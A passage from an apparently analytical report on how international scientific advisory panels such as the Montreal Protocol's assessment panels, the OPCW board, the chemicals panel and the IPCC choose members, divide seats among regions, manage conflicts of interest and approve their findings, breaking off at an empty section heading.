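### Industry specialists on the ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer, relies much more heavily on individual experts. Its three assessment panels cover the state of the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss on health and ecosystems, and what can replace the harmful substances and at what cost. The last of these, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, has about 20 members, but committees on particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and fire suppression, do most of its detailed work. Including committee members, the total is well over a hundred.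 Governments nominate experts, the parties to the treaty jointly appoint the panel's members, and the committee heads appoint most committee members. All of them serve as individuals. They may tell the parties which options exist and what these would cost, but they may not recommend a policy.

Many of these specialists come from companies that make or use the substances. This arrangement worked well in the early years, although it sounds unwise. The parties needed to know whether factories could manage without chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the people who ran factories knew best. Electronics manufacturers, for example, used a CFC to clean circuit boards. Engineers from the large firms found that they could clean with water instead, or solder in a way that left nothing to clean, and the committee on solvents told others about these methods. Experts on fire protection pointed out that much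 of the halon reaching the atmosphere came from tests, training and leaks, so users could cut emissions sharply before anyone had found a perfect substitute.

In 1989 the first technology assessment concluded that countries could cut their use of the main CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. The treaty then required only a 50 per cent cut. In 1990 the parties agreed to a full phase-out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They have now phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls, and the scientific panel expects the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

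The panels were only one reason the treaty succeeded. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, some of them stood to profit from selling replacements, and the treaty included trade restrictions and a fund for developing countries. Industry then replaced CFCs in many uses with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those as well.

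Using industry specialists caused much more trouble over methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops. Industrialised countries were to stop using it by 2005, except where they could show a critical need. The United States alone asked to keep using more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. A committee of specialists judged each request, and some members had ties to the growers and fumigation companies that wanted the exemptions. Their work had moved from reporting on what an industry could do in general to making decisions that were worth money to identifiable people. The disagreement grew serious enough that the parties held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. That year they also revised the committee's working procedures and required members to disclose their interests.

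In 2012 the parties adopted conflict-of-interest guidelines for the whole technology panel. They also set a goal of drawing about half its experts from developing countries, and asked the panel to publish a list of missing expertise so that governments could nominate people who had it. Money still affects who can serve. The treaty's funds pay for experts from developing countries to travel to meetings, but those from richer countries must usually find a sponsor, which is easiest for people whose employer or government has a stake in the outcome.

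### Choosing the number of seats

The size of these panels has little scientific basis. Revill and colleagues report that the European Union chose to have seven chief advisors after research suggested that an odd number was better and that fewer than five people could not cover enough of science. The OPCW board began with 20 seats. The OPCW increased this to 25 to help the Director-General find both the right spread of expertise and a fair distribution among regions, according to its *Addition of Five Seats to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2004). One member of a 25-seat board told Revill and colleagues that this size was about right because the group was still manageable but had room for different disciplines and schools of thought.

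UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon created a Scientific Advisory Board in 2013 to advise him on science for sustainable development. It had 25 members by Revill's count, and UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, ran its secretariat. The board produced a final report in 2016 and lapsed when Ban left office. In August 2023 his successor, António Guterres, set up a new board with only seven outside scientists, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li. The new board also includes the chief scientists of UN agencies, the rector of the UN's university and the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and it can call on a network of scientific institutions outside the UN.

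The job of the seven people on the new board is closer to deciding which subjects deserve the Secretary-General's attention and finding people who know about them. Seven people cannot represent world science, and the board does not really depend on them to do so. The EU's seven advisors work in a similar way, supported by a staff of about 20 and a consortium of around a hundred academies that reviews the evidence. A panel this small is cheap only if someone else funds the institutions that support it.

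Governments have tended to choose a larger number of members for a panel that must write its own assessment. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the UN had last studied in the late 1980s. The resolution called for 21 members, serving as individuals, to examine the consequences for areas including climate, health, farming and the world economy. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 144 states voted for it, 30 abstained, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. The full Assembly adopted it that December. Guterres named the members in July 2025, and the panel is due to deliver its final report in 2027.

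With 21 seats, the panel can have perhaps two or three members for each of its main subjects and several from each region. The UN's AI panel has almost twice as many seats, but it has to report every year on a field that changes much faster than the physics of smoke in the upper atmosphere. The best starting point for choosing a panel's size is probably the number of separate subjects it must assess, though governments usually start with the number of regions.

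### How small panels go wrong

A small panel can lose its expertise in a whole field when one or two people leave. This nearly happened to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Six members completed their second terms in 2009, and the terms of at least ten more were to end in 2010, so at least 16 of the 25 seats might have changed hands within two years. Revill and colleagues quote a warning, made at the time, of "a severe gap in the expertise" of the board. The parties extended the terms of ten members, five by one year and five by two, according to OPCW's *Terms of Office of Members of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2009), although Revill and colleagues write that the Director-General extended only five. The extensions spread the departures over several years, and by 2024 only four members were due to leave. Staggering the first appointments would have avoided the emergency.

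A small panel can also develop gaps in expertise slowly, which become clear when it has to invite outsiders to explain matters central to its own reports. Working groups help fill these gaps if someone on the panel knows enough to recognize that a group is needed.

A small panel can leave regions thinly covered. Between 1998 and 2019, members of the board and its working groups came from 44 states, less than a quarter of the treaty's parties, according to the OPCW's *Science Advice Diplomacy and Communication* (2019). Adding seats has a limited effect, because a highly technical field may have few specialists worldwide, and most of them may work in the same few countries. The AI group's 15 members worked in 12 countries, with three members at British institutions. The group partly made up for this by inviting speakers, including at least one from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Invited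 speakers can correct a panel's understanding of conditions in countries such as Brazil or Morocco, but they have no say in its conclusions.

Whoever appoints a panel can also come to control it. Early signs would be that only agreeable members are reappointed and that the panel's reports never contain anything unwelcome to their recipient. The OPCW's Director-General has enough power over its board for this to happen. The rules offer some protection, because the members elect their own chair and the Director-General may dismiss a member only for just cause, under a procedure that provides for reporting the dismissal to the parties. But since all the members owe their seats to the Director-General, the board is only as independent as the Director-General, whom governments can pressure. In 2002 the parties removed José Bustani from the post after a campaign led by the United States, and an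 international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

The most common failure is probably that nobody acts on the advice. Ban's board had distinguished members and direct access to the head of the UN, but its mandate depended on him, and no government had to respond to what it wrote. The OPCW board has the advantage of preparing a report every five years for the governments' review of how the treaty is operating, and the treaty requires that review to take scientific developments into account. The Director-General also responds to the board in writing, which makes it harder to ignore a recommendation without rejecting it.

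The nuclear war panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027, but no treaty body has to act on its findings. Three of the governments whose weapons it is studying voted against creating it. They have no seats on the panel from which to weaken the report, but they can truthfully object that they did not ask for it.

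## Choosing the members and keeping them independent

Once governments agree on a panel of individuals, an organiser calls for names, screens the candidates for competence, balances the list by field, region and sex, makes the appointments and later replaces members who leave. Governments argue mostly about who makes the appointments, but the call for names may matter more, because scientists can't be appointed if their names never reach the list.

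### Where the names come from

One person with experience of these bodies told Revill and colleagues that nomination by states can "limit the pool of possible participants". A ministry puts forward people it knows, who often work for the government already, and it has little reason to name a scientist who has criticised it. Some governments nominate no one, which excludes all their scientists. But because governments have already accepted the panel's members, they will find it harder to dismiss its report as the work of strangers.

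An open call attracts far more candidates. The UN's AI panel had about 65 for every seat. But somebody has to read all those applications, and applicants are more likely than others in their field to have secure jobs, employers willing to release them and good English. Some also apply because they badly want a particular outcome.

A secretariat can also pick the members itself. Staff of the European Union's Scientific Advice Mechanism select its seven chief advisors, and a department director at the World Health Organization (WHO) selected the 12 members of a committee on malaria vaccines. This is the quickest method, and the staff usually know the subject, but they are likely to choose people they have already met. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court fills a scientific board with leaders or representatives of its constituent organisations. Those organisations therefore do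 much of the screening, and a field without a strong association may have no seat.

Screening is probably the step governments like least. In the survey of states bound by the Biological Weapons Convention, 39 of 41 called technical expertise an important or essential criterion for membership. But when Revill and colleagues asked about safeguards, just under half of the 39 states that answered wanted members' technical credentials evaluated. Evaluation is useful only if someone can reject a government's candidate, and the convention has no director-general to do that.

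The membership also depends on whether the organiser balances regions or disciplines first. An organiser who fills regional quotas first may end up with six virologists and nobody who understands DNA synthesis. Starting with the disciplines avoids this but may leave a region with a single seat.

Replacing members requires a similar compromise. Some of the people whom Revill and colleagues interviewed wanted regular turnover to bring in "fresh blood" and remove members who had lost interest. Others pointed out that newcomers take time to learn how a body works. In the survey, 24 of 40 states favoured terms of three to five years. An open call can make replacement easier, because the organiser can keep a list of good candidates who just missed a seat.

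### Expertise and geography at the World Health Organization

*Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a 2018 study by Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, examines unusually closely how staff choose committee members. The researchers listed 68 people at WHO headquarters, and 41 agreed to an interview between March and June 2016. Six of the interviews were pilots, so the analysis covers the other 35. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they concerned the quality, relevance or legitimacy of advice, and compared them with WHO's written guidance. The committees ranged from permanent groups, such as the one that selects essential medicines, to panels that write a single clinical guideline.

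All the interviewees rated geographical spread highly, but they disagreed about its drawbacks. One warned that an organiser who makes it the priority in a very technical area "may miss the science and the expertise that you need". Another said that many of the real experts on their unit's topics were in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands. A third had met experts from rich countries who did not know the conditions in which people would have to apply their guidelines. For advice of that kind, a committee drawn from only three countries is also technically weaker, so there is much less of a trade-off between geographical spread and expertise. The trade-off is probably greatest for narrow laboratory questions that have the same answer everywhere.

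Staff also described how a committee can become narrow unintentionally. Governments wanted advice quickly, so staff turned to people they had worked with before, whom one interviewee called "the usual suspects". Another had seen colleagues rely on a "club of people" who all held the same view. That interviewee thought this was avoidable, because staff who searched harder, repeatedly if necessary, could find a balanced group without conflicts of interest. If so, part of the apparent worldwide shortage of experts is a shortage of staff time, which an organisation can fix much more cheaply. Interviewees suggested keeping larger rosters of experts and, over the longer term, helping poorer countries to train more of them.

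Besides regional balance, several of them wanted fewer academics and more people who had run health programmes. Others admitted that WHO sometimes convened a committee for "political cover", or to float an idea it was not ready to endorse. An organiser who wants cover has a reason to choose members who will provide it, and rules on regional balance would not prevent this.

The study is good evidence about the choices organisers face, but much weaker evidence about which choices lead to better advice, because the researchers interviewed only WHO staff and did not measure the quality of the committees' output.

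### Where the IPCC's authors come from

The IPCC's author lists show how far a large body can broaden its membership over time. Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, and the IPCC's leaders, who are scientists elected by governments, select them.

*Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) examines who wrote the first four IPCC assessments, published between 1990 and 2007. More than three-quarters of the authors came from Europe and North America. About 45 per cent of countries, all of them developing, had never had an author. A country's income, population and university education, and whether it spoke English, all helped explain how many authors it had.

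The IPCC has since drawn a larger share of its authors from developing countries, without guaranteeing any country a place. For the sixth assessment, it chose 721 experts in 2018, of whom 44 per cent came from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 37 per cent in the fifth. For the seventh, it chose 664 experts from 111 countries in 2025, and about half came from those two groups. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the earlier count, because "economies in transition" includes Russia and other European countries.

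Choosing members from more countries may add fewer new perspectives than it seems to. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera et al., 2016) traced the careers of the researchers who assessed ways to cut emissions for the IPCC's fifth assessment. A large share had trained at American and British institutions, wherever they later worked, and a small number regularly wrote papers together. People with the same training can still disagree, and a scientist who returns to Nairobi or Dhaka knows things that a former classmate in London does not. Still, nationality is a poor proxy for school of thought, so an organiser who wants different schools represented has to look for them directly.

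### Fixed regional seats on the chemical committees

Two treaties on dangerous chemicals use fixed regional quotas to fill the committees that review proposals to add chemicals to their lists. The Rotterdam Convention lets governments decide whether to accept imports of listed chemicals and pesticides, and the Stockholm Convention restricts or bans pollutants that persist for years and build up in living things. Governments care a great deal about who sits on each committee because a producing country can lose a market as a result of its recommendation.

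Kohler studied the negotiations over these seats in *Science, PIC and POPs* (2006). Negotiators wanted a group small enough to work but still representative of the countries with a stake, including those that profit from a chemical and those that suffer from it. The Rotterdam Convention's interim committee had 29 members from seven regions. When the treaty took effect in 2004, the parties switched to the UN's five regional groups and 31 members. Africa and Asia-Pacific got eight seats each, the Western group seven, Latin America and the Caribbean five, and Central and Eastern Europe three. North America, which had been its own region, now had to share the Western group's seats with western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. A year later the parties to the Stockholm Convention used the same split for their own committee, which they created through decision *SC-1/7*.

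For most of the world, seats are divided nearly in proportion to the number of states in each region. If all UN members took part, there would be about seven states per seat in Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, and nearly eight in Eastern Europe, but only four in the Western group.

In practice, a regional group first agrees which of its countries will have a turn on the committee. Each of those governments then designates an expert, and the treaty's conference appoints the experts. The treaties require only expertise in managing chemicals or, under the Stockholm Convention, in assessing them, so a regulator qualifies as easily as a toxicologist. This suits committees that spend much of their time examining files from national regulators. The Rotterdam committee's agenda for September 2026 included up to 22 notifications on eight chemicals, seven of them pesticides, according to Earth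 Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)*.

States without a seat can attend as observers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–10 November 2006* (2006) recorded 30 members, 33 government observers and representatives of 14 non-governmental organisations at the Stockholm committee's second meeting. Observers let governments follow the evidence before they have to vote on it at the conference, but their presence also makes it harder for a member to depart from the national position. In 2009 the committee had to vote to continue its review of the pesticide endosulfan because the member from India, then the largest producer, objected. A single member could slow the review but not stop it, because the treaty allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails.

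### Dividing 21 seats

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiate in three groups: the Western Group, the Eastern European Group, and the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States. In 2019 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed an expert forum with 21 members, seven from each group. Revill and colleagues point out that the proposal did not account for how many countries each group contains.

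The effect is large. The table uses round figures for the groups that add up to the 183 parties the treaty had in 2021.

| Regional group | States (rounded) | Seats, equal split | States per seat | Seats, proportional split | States per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 30 | 7 | 4.3 | 3 | 10.0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 7 | 3.3 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Non-Aligned and Other | 130 | 7 | 18.6 | 15 | 8.7 |

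A proportional split of 21 seats among 183 states gives one seat for every 8.7 states. The groups' shares are then 3.4, 2.6 and 14.9 seats. Rounding these down fills 19 seats, and the remaining two go to the groups with the largest fractions, the Non-Aligned and the Eastern European.

Under the equal split, an Eastern European state has more than five times the representation of a non-aligned one. If terms last five years and every state in a group must serve once before any serves twice, the non-aligned group would need about 93 years to get through its members, and the Eastern European group about 16. With 15 seats, the non-aligned group would still need about 43 years, which is far too long for rotation to be satisfactory.

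A serious argument for the equal split is that each group can block a consensus decision and may refuse a design that leaves it with three seats. Under the proportional split, one group would hold 15 of 21 seats, enough to win a two-thirds vote alone. Governments that insist on equal numbers are probably assuming that members will not speak for themselves, since otherwise one group's majority should not matter.

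A designer could also give every group three seats and divide the other 12 by group size. The Western Group would then have five seats, the Eastern European Group four and the non-aligned group 12, a majority but less than two-thirds. The two smaller groups would have about six states per seat and the largest about 11. None of these formulas reflects where the specialists are, but with 12 or 15 seats to fill, the largest group could more easily include several disciplines as well as several regions.

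### Declarations, instructions, money and removal

WHO staff told Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen that a committee needs to be independent of the organisation that convenes it, its members' employers and whoever receives the advice. Most of the usual safeguards protect against influence from only one of these.

The most common safeguard is a declaration of interests. At WHO, members should update theirs before each meeting and stay out of discussions in which they have a conflict. Interviewees thought WHO gave too little attention to non-financial interests. One asked whether someone from a non-governmental organisation with projects in the field could be objective, and said that WHO did not examine members' institutions in that way. Another worried about applying the rules rigidly, because many universities take money from drug companies. If WHO excluded everyone who worked at such a university,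 it might be left with people "completely out of the business".

Declarations of interest also do little good if outsiders can't read them. In 2009 an emergency committee advised WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, on declaring an influenza pandemic. WHO kept the members' names private, which Chan said was to protect them from commercial and other influences. The *British Medical Journal* criticised the secrecy in 2010, since vaccine makers stood to earn a great deal from a pandemic. An official review found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it recommended that WHO disclose members' identities and relevant relationships when proposing them. WHO had to defend advice that may have been sound against suspicions that earlier disclosure could have settled.

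Someone also has to check the declarations of interest. Each member of the Rotterdam committee signs one before taking part, but governments have the primary responsibility for compliance and must exercise due diligence when they choose an expert, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Declaration of conflicts of interest*. A government that wants to protect its pesticide industry is poorly placed to judge whether its own candidate is too close to that industry.

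To protect members from government pressure, some WHO terms of reference say they may neither "seek nor accept instructions" from any government. Staff said they often had to remind people that they were not there to represent their country. The ban is easy to adopt, and a member under pressure can cite it. But it doesn't help when a member already knows what the ministry wants, and Smallwood's work on the OPCW board suggests this is the more common problem. It also can't make an employer release someone. In February 2025 the American government stopped Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of an IPCC working group, from travelling to a meeting in China. NASA also ended the contract for staff who supported her group.

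Paying for travel from a common fund reduces this dependence, though it could not have helped Calvin. WHO covers reasonable expenses but pays no fee, and one interviewee thought that payment would itself create a conflict of interest. However, unpaid work favours people whose employers will support it, as on the ozone panels. The source of the fund also matters. WHO relies increasingly on voluntary contributions, and staff worried about donors who might pay for a clinical trial and also want to pay for the guideline that would judge the treatment. The researchers describe a practice in which funders may observe a meeting but may not help to assess the evidence or write the advice.

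The power to remove a member is the hardest to design well. An organiser needs it for members who hide an interest or never attend, but could also use it to punish an unwelcome opinion. Requiring the organiser to state a reason and publish the decision helps, but this doesn't protect members whose terms are ending, because nobody has to explain why a member was not reappointed. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, lost the chair of the IPCC when his term ended in 2002. ExxonMobil had sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have him replaced. The American government backed Rajendra Pachauri, who won the election by 76 votes to 49. Developing countries had their own reasons to want a chair from India, so the memo does not prove that the company decided the outcome.

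A longer, non-renewable term would remove much of the members' incentive to please whoever controls reappointment. One person interviewed by Revill and colleagues thought a staggered six-year cycle reasonable for the Biological Weapons Convention. The body would lose good members sooner than necessary, but that seems acceptable where the same governments nominate the members and receive their advice.

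### Industry experts and the chemicals panel

The new panel on chemicals, waste and pollution has to choose its members and keep them independent in a field where companies hold much of the evidence. When governments asked for the panel in 2022, they wanted it to be able to deal with conflicts of interest and "safeguard commercially sensitive information", as Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023) notes. These aims are hard to combine because a manufacturer's unpublished tests may be the best evidence on a substance, but outside scientists cannot check a finding based on data they cannot see.

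Most of the argument concerns the Interdisciplinary Expert Committee, which will help define the panel's reports and select the experts who prepare them. A bias in its membership could therefore affect the choice of authors for every report. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025), governments agreed when they created the panel that the five UN regions would nominate the committee's members. Several delegations wanted members with policy expertise, while others thought that policy belonged in the plenary, the panel's governing meeting of states. They settled on "socioeconomic" expertise.

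Some delegations wanted to keep non-governmental groups out of the committee's meetings to shield its scientists from vested interests. Others replied that these groups could help countries with few specialists of their own. Governments agreed that the groups may observe but not vote or block consensus. They did not decide whether states could object to the groups' presence. A proposal to let every government observe failed because opponents thought it would make the committee more political. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025), by scientists at the Royal Society of Chemistry and Imperial College London, goes further by proposing that the committee include scientists from civil society.

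In a 2023 submission, *Operating Principles Governing the Work of the Panel*, the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) argued for choosing the panel's experts "solely based on scientific rigor and proven expertise". It cautioned against excluding any affiliation by default and recommended managing conflicts of interest through rules like those of the IPCC, IPBES and the Montreal Protocol. The argument has some force because people who make chemicals know about production, uses and substitutes. A blanket ban would exclude even careful company toxicologists, and it would not screen out academics who do careless work.

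Critics answer that the industry has a long record of creating doubt about evidence that threatened its sales. Andreas Schäffer and colleagues reviewed this record in a 2023 article, which the Green Science Policy Institute summarised in *Scientists flag conflicts of interest ahead of UN plastic and chemical talks* (2023). They recommended strict rules, regular audits of the panel's work and as much transparency as possible. They also warned against confusing a conflict of interest with a bias, a distinction Stockholm University also makes in a policy brief. Every expert has a point of view, but a conflict involves a financial or related interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage.

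By this test, a toxicologist whose employer sells the chemical has a conflict of interest, but an ecologist who dislikes pesticides only has an opinion. The distinction is useful, but critics should not apply it only to companies. A campaign group that raises money by warning about a chemical also has a financial interest in the finding, though usually a much smaller one.

Company experts have a mixed record on the bodies that the industry offers as models. They helped the Montreal Protocol's panels find substitutes for CFCs but caused trouble over the methyl bromide exemptions. IPBES included scientists from Bayer and Syngenta, which sell insecticides, in the group chosen to help write its assessment of pollinators, and other researchers objected publicly in 2014. The 2016 assessment still described a broad range of harm from insecticides. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody can know how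 a different group would have worded the assessment.

The chemicals panel will often have to judge whether products cause harm, and employees of the companies that make them have the most at stake in the answer. It would be safer to let them submit data, answer questions and comment on drafts without giving them a say in the conclusions. The industry would lose the equal treatment it asked for, but the panel would still have access to most of its knowledge. IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement, with a separate review process for information from industry. IPEN also wants to drop most of the draft procedures for protecting commercial secrets, pointing out that neither the IPCC nor IPBES has such procedures.

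Small changes of wording in the draft conflict-of-interest policy would decide who has to declare what. UNEP circulated an early version in November 2023, in its *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel*, and governments have since put much of the text in brackets. One dispute is whether experts must declare interests from the past four years or only current ones. If only current interests count, a scientist who left a pesticide company last month would not have to report that job. Another bracketed phrase would limit disclosure to interests that are "significant and relevant", which would leave experts to judge first whether their own interests qualify. IPEN wants a committee to make that judgement, the panel to publish the results, and the policy to cover reviewers and partner organisations as well as authors.

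Some developing countries feared that wealthy donors would choose what the panel studies. In 2025, governments agreed that donors may not attach conditions to contributions or reserve them for particular activities unless the plenary decides otherwise. A draft rule, which IPEN supports, would also prevent private contributions from exceeding public ones in any two-year period. For money tied to a particular activity, IPEN prefers the IPBES system, in which the plenary must approve any single contribution above 300,000 dollars.

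The plenary has adopted none of this. At its first meeting, in February 2026, it elected a chair and most of its bureau but could not agree on rules of procedure, an agenda or a trust fund, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). Delegates settled 12 of the 50 draft rules and discussed the expert committee only in general terms.

A contested nomination caused much of the panel's trouble. The Eastern European countries had not agreed on their candidates for the bureau, and Russia opposed any vote that its nominee might lose. Borrowing the UN Environment Assembly's rules would have allowed such a vote, so Russia and others insisted that the panel finish its own rules first. The expert committee could face the same problem, because the regional groups will also nominate its members. The panel would need a rule for breaking deadlocks, such as a secret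 ballot within the region, before the nominations arrive.

Ninety of the panel's members sent people to informal talks on the rules in Bangkok in October 2026. According to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*, the chair and interim secretariat plan to explain the results online on 14 December. The plenary has not yet resumed its first session, and the expert committee has no members. One advantage of the delay is that delegates can still agree on what the conflict-of-interest policy requires experts to disclose without knowing whose candidate it would exclude.

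## Reaching findings and deciding who approves the text

Once an organiser has chosen good members, they must combine what they know and agree on a text. Research on groups suggests that this is harder than it sounds, and that adding members can make it harder.

### Why groups overlook what only one member knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), by Garold Stasser and William Titus, describes the best-known experiment. Groups of four students read about three candidates for president of the student body and then chose one. When every student had read everything, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of that candidate's good points, although the four together had seen them all. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose that candidate. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, because nobody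 can see which option is best until members pool their information.

Suppose three experts must recommend one of two methods for detecting a toxin. There are six good reasons to choose method A and three to choose method B. Each expert knows all three reasons for B but only two of the reasons for A, and no two experts know the same reasons for A. Each therefore prefers B at first. If they pooled everything they knew, they would prefer A.

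Suppose each expert has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. All three know each reason for B, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. Only one expert knows each reason for A, so it has a 40 per cent chance of coming up. On average the group hears about 2.4 reasons for each method, which is unlikely to change the minds of three experts who already favour B. If ten experts all knew the reasons for B, each reason would come up more than 99 per cent of the time. A fact known to only one of them would have at most a 40 per cent chance, and probably less, because each member would have less time to speak.

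Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Most of these experiments used students who had just met, had less than an hour and could not look anything up. Members of an expert panel work together for months, circulate drafts and know roughly who understands what. This probably helps, since later experiments found that groups discuss more of the unshared facts when members know who is expert in what. But experts can still neglect unshared facts. In 1996 James Larson and colleagues showed each member of three-person hospital teams a slightly different video of the same patient, and the teams talked more about the details everyone had seen. A chair can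 reduce the problem with little effort by asking members to write down their evidence before the first discussion.

### Whether diverse groups beat the ablest

People who want a broad membership often cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each searcher had three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checked the numbers that many places ahead, moved whenever one was higher, and stopped when none of its steps led to a higher number. Searchers in a team took turns, each starting where the last one had got stuck. Teams of ten random searchers reached an average of about 94.5 out of 100, compared with 92.6 for teams of the ten searchers that did best alone. The best searchers had similar step lengths, so they tended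 to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has very little content. It assumes that wherever one searcher gets stuck short of the best answer, some other searcher can improve on it. It also allows the population to grow until the team of the "best" consists of copies of a single searcher. It then compares that team with a crowd that, by assumption, can always make progress. Thompson thought the simulation showed only the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

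Daniel Singer replied in 2019 with simulations in which diversity itself did improve the results. But the same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the advantage depended on the numbers being random. Teams of the best individuals did better when neighbouring numbers were similar, so that skill on one problem carried over to the next, as expertise does in most sciences.

The simulated searchers also recognise a better answer as soon as one of them finds it, whereas experts can disagree for years about which answer is better. The model is a reasonable argument against choosing ten people with the same training, but it gives little reason to think that a seat for every country would improve the findings.

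### Consensus, votes and recorded dissent

Members can settle a finding by consensus or by vote, or publish a text that records their disagreement. A vote is quick, but a count of 14 to 7 doesn't show which side has the better evidence, and the losing side may disown the report. Recording dissent preserves the minority's reasons, but it also gives opponents of the main finding something to quote. Consensus forces the majority to answer objections and produces the report that is hardest to dismiss, but it also gives every member a veto.

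The more seats a panel has, the more likely that veto is to weaken its findings. Suppose a panel can describe some harm as "very likely", "likely" or "possible". Each member has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting "very likely", including a 1 per cent chance of rejecting "likely" as well. Everyone accepts "possible". If members decide independently, a panel with *n* seats keeps "very likely" with probability 0.95ⁿ, and writes at least "likely" with probability 0.99ⁿ.

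| Seats | Panel writes "very likely" | Panel writes "likely" | Panel writes "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| 25 | 28% | 50% | 22% |
| 40 | 13% | 54% | 33% |
| 193 | Under 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

The evidence is the same in every row of the table. With a two-thirds vote, all four panels would keep the strongest wording more than 99 per cent of the time. The real effect of adding seats is smaller than the table shows, because colleagues can persuade an objector and governments tend to object in blocs. The strongest wording may also be wrong, in which case a lone objector improves the text by blocking it.

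### How the IPCC divides the work

The IPCC had 195 member governments before the United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave. They meet as a plenary to decide which reports to produce and to approve each outline. Governments start arguing over wording at the outline stage. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed references to "fossil fuel" in an outline.

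Authors then write the reports in three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. They reach findings through repeated discussion and do not vote, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains in arguing that AI researchers should learn from the process. Where the authors remain uncertain, they use terms with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. Governments comment on the drafts, but the authors decide how to respond.

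Governments accept the full report as a whole and approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. The full report usually runs to more than a thousand pages, and the summary to about 30. According to the IPCC (2024), acceptance means that governments consider the report a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, and it involves no line-by-line discussion.

At an IPCC approval session, the chair projects a sentence on a screen and the authors responsible for it explain the evidence. Delegates ask for changes, and the authors judge whether each proposal fits the underlying chapters. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors informally in a "huddle". If many do, the chair creates a contact group with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any agreed wording goes back to the plenary, which approves it if nobody asks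 to speak. If governments cannot agree, they can record the disagreement or delete the sentence. Changing a finding without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, but the authors are under strong pressure to compromise.

A minority of the 195 governments do most of the talking. Hughes (2024) found in *The Politics of Approval* that an average of 111 attended the sessions that approved the final summary of each assessment. Of the 177 countries that had attended at least one of these sessions, 104 sent a single delegate. One delegate cannot follow two contact groups at once, so a country can have a veto and still have little influence over text discussed while its delegate is in another room or asleep. In the working group sessions of the sixth assessment, about 30 delegations spoke regularly. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States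 accounted for 59 per cent of recorded interventions.

Allowing countries to record their dissent can protect a finding. In Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation objected to text that a contact group had already settled without Saudi involvement. Hughes recounts that Saudi Arabia withdrew one objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. Governments generally prefer to record their reservations in the minutes, where fewer people will see them.

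### The 2010 review

Line-by-line approval by governments did not prevent an embarrassing mistake in the IPCC's 2007 report on impacts, which wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The statement was in a chapter, and governments do not approve chapters line by line. Reviewers had questioned it, but the authors did not deal properly with their comments.

After the error became public, UN Secretary-General Ban and the IPCC's chair, Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's August 2010 report called for review editors to be stricter in ensuring that authors answer comments, and for a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC adopted the following year. It also recommended that governments send written comments before the approval session, to reduce the number of changes proposed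 from the floor, but did not propose ending government approval. A senior member of the impacts group had told the reviewers that one person chaired the group's whole 2007 session, including a final stretch of more than 24 hours, and that this was "not very effective".

### What governments removed in 2014

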